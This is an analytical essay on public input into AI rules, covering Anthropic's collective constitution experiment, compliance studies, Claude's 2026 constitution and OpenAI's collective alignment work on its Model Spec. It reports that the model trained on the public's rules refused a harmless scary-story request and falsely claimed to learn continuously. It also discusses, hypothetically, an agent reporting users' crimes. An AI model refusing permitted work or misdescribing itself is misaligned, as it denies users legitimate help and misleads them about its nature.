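The effect of the constitutions is easier to see in individual answers than in the scores. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public constitution answered no and explained the evidence for the Apollo missions. The other model replied that it had no view "on controversial claims like whether the moon landing was fake". Most people would find the first answer more useful, and it is what one would expect from rules that stress facts and objectivity.

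Some of the public's rules had worse effects. One favours responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement", and when the researchers asked the model trained on the public's rules whether it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and described itself as continuously learning. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution correctly explained that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change with new experiences. A participant in the OpenAI roundtable had held the same misconception about chatbots as the public model expressed. The public model also refused a harmless request for a very scary story about death, apparently because of a principle that prefers the "least scary" response.

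These examples cannot show how often the models behaved differently, because two of the researchers read both constitutions and wrote prompts that they hoped would produce contrasting answers, and the published pairs are the ones that did. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution. In one prompt, they quoted a public principle about accuracy and asked the models whether they agreed with it. The public model said yes, but that does not show that its answers are accurate.

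In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested compliance one principle at a time. They trained a small open model, based on Meta's Llama 3, on Anthropic's 58 principles. The trained model and the original each answered 300 prompts, and a separate copy of Llama 3 judged which answer better fitted each principle. A win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference. The trained model won 63% of the time on avoiding aggression and 62% on not posing as a medical authority, but only 26% on friendliness and 25% on putting humanity first. Its average over all the principles was 45.5%, so by this measure training on the constitution had made the model slightly worse at following it.

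Kyrychenko and colleagues concluded that models learn rules against bad behaviour more easily than rules in favour of good behaviour. Their data contain exceptions, including the principle with the lowest win rate, which was negatively framed. If the pattern holds, it is a problem for the public constitution, because more than half of its principles are positive. They also found that when a model used a positive principle to choose between two answers, the odds that it picked the one people preferred were 27% higher than with a negative principle. Positive rules may therefore describe what people want more accurately but be harder to train into a model.

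The study did not include a model trained on the public constitution, so its results are only indirect evidence about it. It also used a much simpler training method than Anthropic did, and its small evaluator may misjudge abstract principles. Still, a model trained on only 15 of the 58 principles did better than the one trained on all 58 in two of three safety tests, and slightly worse in the third. This suggests that Anthropic's researchers might have been able to set a higher cut-off for consensus in 2023 and train on a much shorter list.

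### What reached Claude

Anthropic used one of the public's ideas in Claude 3, a family of models it announced in March 2024. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company added a principle about understanding people with disabilities and being accessible to them, and credits the principle to Collective Constitutional AI. Most of the other principles were the same as those Anthropic had published in May 2023, before the public vote.

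Of the 2023 pilots, this one led to the change that is easiest to trace from participants' statements to a product. The change was a single added principle, unrelated to objectivity, the strongest theme of the public constitution. Anthropic wrote that the new principle had reduced stereotype bias. The 2023 experiment cannot confirm this because it replaced the whole constitution at once, so any of the other principles might have caused the improvement.

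In January 2026 Anthropic gave up the list format. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a long document that sets out the company's aims for Claude and mostly explains the reasons for them, with a few absolute prohibitions. It argues that narrow rules can teach a model the wrong lesson. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does the person no good, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping.

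When Anthropic announced the new constitution, it said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, and would probably consult experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology again. It did not mention a public vote or survey. The version of *Claude's Constitution* online in late November 2026 credits many people "at Anthropic and beyond", along with several Claude models.

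The new format also makes the experiment harder to repeat. People can vote on "AI should be respectful" in a few seconds, and researchers can add the winning statement to a list. A document that explains how to weigh honesty against compassion needs a consistent argument, which votes on separate sentences cannot produce. The public could still set the document's priorities or comment on a draft, but participants would need more time and background than the 1,002 Americans had.

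Anthropic has continued to ask outsiders for their views in other ways. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, nearly 81,000 Claude users took part in a study, published in March 2026, about how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. The team behind the study says it uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour. Participants came from 159 countries (Anthropic, 2026), but all of them already used Claude. In May, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* described talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In both efforts, Anthropic collected opinions and interpreted them itself, whereas the 2023 participants voted on the wording of rules that were then used in training.

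## Who takes part, what is left out and who decides: objections and replies

### Voting without discussion

About 2,000 people took part in the two American pilots of 2023, and only six discussed their views with anyone at the company concerned. In deliberative theories of democracy, a public decision gets its authority from people weighing each other's reasons. On that view, the pilots mostly counted opinions that nobody had examined.

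Huang and colleagues contrast this tradition with social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences fairly, and present wiki surveys as an attempt to combine the strengths of both. That description is only partly right, because participants could vote on each other's ideas, but nobody had to defend a view or learned why others rejected it. Huang and colleagues concede that deliberation could produce "a more reflective public voice", and that examples of a model's behaviour would have helped people see what an abstract rule does in practice.

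The Collective Intelligence Project replied that its roundtable with OpenAI showed that people are able and willing to have complex conversations about AI. But the organisers had first spoken to each volunteer for 15 to 30 minutes to check that they were serious, so the roundtable shows only that some people are able and willing to do this.

Taiwan's 2024 deliberative poll gives a rough idea of how much the lack of discussion matters. Between the first and second surveys, support for nine of the ten proposals in the earlier table moved by less than ten percentage points, and only support for disclosing algorithms fell sharply. If the discussion caused these changes, a quick vote would have been close to people's considered opinion on most questions and far from it on one. Organisers cannot easily tell beforehand where discussion will change opinion most, but they could take the leading statements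 from a large vote to a small deliberating group and see which ones keep their support.

### Whose opinions count

Both samples included only Americans, though many of the companies' users live in other countries. In the Anthropic experiment, the organisers also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. They had no data on race because the survey company's tools did not cover it, and for privacy and ethical reasons they did not break down the votes by the demographic data they did have. The published results therefore do not show whether Black Americans, or people on low incomes, supported the rules that went into the constitution.

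If familiarity with AI tends to go with enthusiasm for it, the organisers' familiarity test may have screened out sceptics as well as spam. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) describes a small conference at Berkeley on public feedback about AI, where one speaker presented polls in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about the technology and a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. Passing the organisers' test required much less familiarity than using Claude does, so the bias was probably smaller than the gap in those polls.

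Dai argues more broadly that the choice of a public also determines which concerns come up. Users can describe what a chatbot did for them or to them, but a sample of users leaves out people who avoid AI and job applicants whom employers screen with it. Recruited study participants can answer the same questions under controlled conditions, but academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 American states, and the people at the conference were unsure how this affects who signs up. Letting anyone report a problem should reach people with direct experience of harm, but it cannot show how common the harm is. Dai still considers polls useful for coarse judgments, and advises against reading more than one significant figure into them.

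The obvious reply is to ask more people in more places. The Collective Intelligence Project now describes its work as bringing global public input into the development and evaluation of advanced AI, and it runs a series of international surveys, Global Dialogues. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge how its models should behave. About a third lived in the United States, which leaves an average of roughly 37 people for each of the other 18 countries. Every participant had to be able to read English. A sample like this can reveal objections that Americans would not think of, but it cannot represent the people of a country such as Kenya or Japan.

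For places where few people have used AI, Huang and colleagues instead suggest spending more time teaching participants about it and adapting the process to local language and customs. This is better than excluding people, since those who know little about AI still have to live with it. It is also harder, as the organisers tried to educate participants in their pilots and still got poor data.

### What the organisers removed

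In the OpenAI survey, one participant wrote that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". The organisers deleted the statement because they could not act on it. OpenAI was not going to close down because of a survey, so the organisers could reasonably leave the idea out of their recommendations. But they should still have let participants vote on it, because the results would have shown how often people preferred having no AI to the safeguards on offer.

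The organisers were also inconsistent. They kept the statement about getting rid of regulations and letting AI run wild, which ranked last, even though OpenAI could not abolish regulations either. As a result, voters could reject that extreme position but never saw the other one.

In the Anthropic experiment, the organisers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity". Huang and colleagues explain that a model could not report anything and that no constitution would enable it to. This was true of a chatbot in 2023, but the technical obstacle has since shrunk. By October 2025, OpenAI's rules for its models covered systems that open web pages and operate a user's computer, and such a system could send a report. Whether it should inform on its users is a question about privacy and loyalty as much as technology. Because the statement was removed, the experiment does not show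 what the public would want the system to do. The organisers rewrote other unsuitable statements, and could have turned this one into a rule about urging users to report crimes.

There is a reasonable defence of this kind of editing. The organisers set their criteria in advance, based them on existing guidelines for Polis, and published the data. When they ran pilots without seed statements, participants were confused and proposed rules unrelated to a chatbot's behaviour. Huang and colleagues also doubt that their seed statements changed the outcome, since the seeds were a small part of the final pool and only the earliest voters were more likely to see them. Yet most of the seeds borrowed from Anthropic's constitution made it into the public one. Either the organisers guessed well what people would support, or professionally written statements have an advantage over those participants write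 themselves.

Organisers have more influence through the question they ask than through what they delete. One survey asked what would make AI safe, and the other asked how a chatbot should behave. Neither asked who should own the technology or when a company should hold back a model. Huang and colleagues warn that their method does not cover organisational and governance decisions, and that it could do harm by drawing attention away from them.

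Participants in OpenAI's 2025 study had even less room to introduce their own ideas. The researchers chose all the prompts and built them around topics already in the company's rules. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same participants, explains that people could write their own criteria for a good answer, but that nobody else saw or rated them. One person's idea therefore could not win the support of hundreds, as it can in a wiki survey.

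### Agreement in principle, conflict in practice

A vote on separate principles will show that most people want a chatbot to be honest and kind, but not how they want it to answer when the two conflict. People may disagree, for example, about what it should tell a grieving man who asks whether calling the doctor sooner would have saved his father. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They chose each principle independently, left the model to settle conflicts between them, and gave all the principles equal weight, although people probably care about some more than others.

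According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the meaning of a legal rule becomes clear as judges apply it to different cases, and judges have to balance competing interests when rules and precedents don't settle a case. If a model's principles are like statutes, the American public wrote some of them in the Anthropic experiment, but the model did all the interpreting and balancing.

OpenAI's 2025 study began with cases. Participants each read between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each one and explained their choices. The criteria showed much of the conflict that abstract principles conceal. Some participants wanted the model to give arguments for and against the claim that a universal basic income would help the American economy, so that users could decide for themselves, while another criterion required a clear, one-sided stance. For a prompt on the economics of polygyny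 in rural Senegal, one criterion required the model to avoid religious commentary and another required it to include Islamic context.

Hitzig and colleagues published about 15,000 such criteria for 986 prompts, including some that contradict each other. They also produced a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants. When they used either version to score new answers, individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer in a pair a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. Averaging removes a lot of disagreement, so a score can predict a crowd's preference better than any one member's.

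Choosing the criteria with the best average ratings comes close to majority rule. To avoid this, the Anthropic experiment used group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the agreement rates of the opinion groups. But this protects only minorities that the software detects as groups. Suppose 1,000 people vote and Polis finds two opinion groups, one of 600 and one of 400. Fifty voters are blind, 30 in the first group and 20 in the second. All 50 reject a rule that favours answers with pictures, and everyone else accepts it. Agreement is 95% in both groups, so the score is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, far above the experiment's cut-off of 0.723. If the software had put the blind voters in their own group, the score would have been close to zero.

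Polis identifies the biggest differences across all the votes, so it is unlikely to pick out 50 people who differ from otherwise similar voters on a handful of statements. Organisers could check separately how blind people or ethnic minorities voted, but they would first need to collect demographic data. Huang and colleagues also had misgivings about this approach, because they did not want to claim that a few participants spoke for a whole demographic group.

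The formula also has the opposite weakness, because any group it detects can block a rule. Blocked rules are dropped, as were the statements weighing individual liberty against the common good. The developer or the model is then left to decide the questions on which the public's values conflict.

OpenAI replies that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone, and raises the possibility of several defaults based on different values. That could work well for tone, or for how readily a chatbot offers opinions. It does not help when one person's preferred setting affects other people, for example when someone asks for help changing their neighbours' votes.

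### What OpenAI did with the advice

OpenAI had been funding experiments in public input since 2023, when it gave grants to ten teams under its "Democratic inputs to AI" programme. In February 2025, it reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that early studies with around 1,000 people had informed some changes to the Model Spec, its published guidelines for how its models should behave. The larger study that August was its most complete attempt to turn public preferences into rule changes.

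The researchers compared people's preferences with the Model Spec by having GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, rank the same four answers according to the document. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

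The 80% agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. If the figure counts pairs of answers, a model that ranked them at random would score 50%. OpenAI also notes that the model had been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from preferences learned from that data rather than from the Model Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec would show how much.

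The researchers then looked for changes that would close the gaps. In one approach, an AI model proposed new wording and tested whether it improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model judged whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher caught things the automated approach missed, such as that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The proposals went to internal review, but nobody showed the participants the final versions.

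Two summaries, the consultancy OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and the news site LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), agree on the main decisions. Readers can check them against the new version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October.

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision in August 2025 | Model Spec in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed | Adopted | Allowed for any topic, politician or party |
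| Allow political content tailored to particular people or groups, which many participants favoured | Declined because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale | Still prohibited |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults, which a large share supported | Deferred for more research and product work | Still prohibited outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts |

OpenAI adopted the first proposal as promised, but the change was small. According to OwnYourAI, the earlier text already allowed general persuasive political content, and the new wording clarified which topics it covered. The other two proposals would have changed what the models do, and OpenAI accepted neither at the time. Both concern rules that users and developers cannot override, which are the rules OpenAI had said public input was least likely to change.

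OpenAI had a good argument on political persuasion. The October document describes a 41-year-old father who asks a chatbot to change his mind about a candidate. The model should offer him general arguments and relevant information, but not an appeal built around his age and his daughters. If it did, anyone could obtain targeted propaganda by pretending to be the target. Someone ranking four answers to the father's request sees only a man who wants help, and has no reason to think of this risk. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* take the same position, ruling out individualised campaign messages even when a human reviews them.

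On erotica, by contrast, OpenAI agreed with the participants in principle, but their answer did not determine when the company would act. People had been asking for a "grown-up mode" since the first Model Spec in May 2024, and in October 2025 OpenAI was still exploring how to provide one. It may well have needed the time to build safeguards for children, which the study had not asked participants to consider.

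In both cases OpenAI could have gone back to the participants, explained the risk and asked again. Its decision would have had much more authority if they had changed their minds, and if they had not, the company would at least have had to explain why it was overruling an informed public. OpenAI did not go back to them, and by its own account the study was a first test of the process.

OpenAI still treats public input as advice. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback as one source of updates, along with internal problems, policy changes and new products. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text.

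### Advice or binding power

Some people would say that this is as it should be. A thousand people recruited online by a company have no mandate from anyone else. Citizens can already bind companies through elected legislatures, and Taiwan's law on scam advertisements changed Meta's conduct far more than the OpenAI survey visibly changed OpenAI's. People with little time or money are also the least likely to take part, so more public participation can add to the influence of those who already have plenty. A company can also use a consultation to make its own choices look democratic. Huang and colleagues recognised this danger and tried not to claim that their participants expressed the will of the American public.

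These are good reasons not to treat a survey as a substitute for law, but weaker reasons to leave everything else to company staff. No parliament is going to decide whether a chatbot should take sides on universal basic income, and many people would be alarmed if one did. Somebody still has to choose, and the choice affects users in countries whose voters have no say over an American company. The Collective Intelligence Project writes that "private defaults become global rules" and that oversight of AI exists in principle but offers little usable leverage.

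How much leverage the public should have is a separate question. A report presented in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* argues that AI governance without public participation will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash. It proposes "docking points" in international bodies, where officials would hear, consider and engage with the results of public deliberations around the world. It names the United Nations' new Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva as opportunities. A docking point would in effect commit governments to listening, but not to changing anything. The report also calls for accountability through "hard civic power", which suggests something stronger than a right to be heard.

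A company can give the public more than an advisory role without giving it full control. Anthropic did this when it committed to training an experimental model on whatever constitution the public produced, although it made no such promise about Claude. The Collective Intelligence Project has proposed that outside organisations run consultations for companies under written agreements, or under independent rules like the charter of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. A company could go further and promise to adopt any proposal with enough support unless the proposal would break the law or a published safety limit, and let an independent panel judge the exceptions. Under such a rule, OpenAI would probably have persuaded the panel to let it keep its ban on tailored political persuasion, but it would have found it harder to postpone allowing erotica for adults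 without saying what had to happen first.

Flaws in the method would also do more harm if the results were binding. A biased sample could then set a rule for more than a billion users instead of just producing a misleading report, and lobby groups would have a strong motive to flood any open poll. A binding process would therefore need random selection, balanced information and time for discussion, which the early pilots gave up for speed. Providing these takes substantial resources. Taiwan's government needed a mass text-message campaign to recruit people for a single afternoon of discussion.
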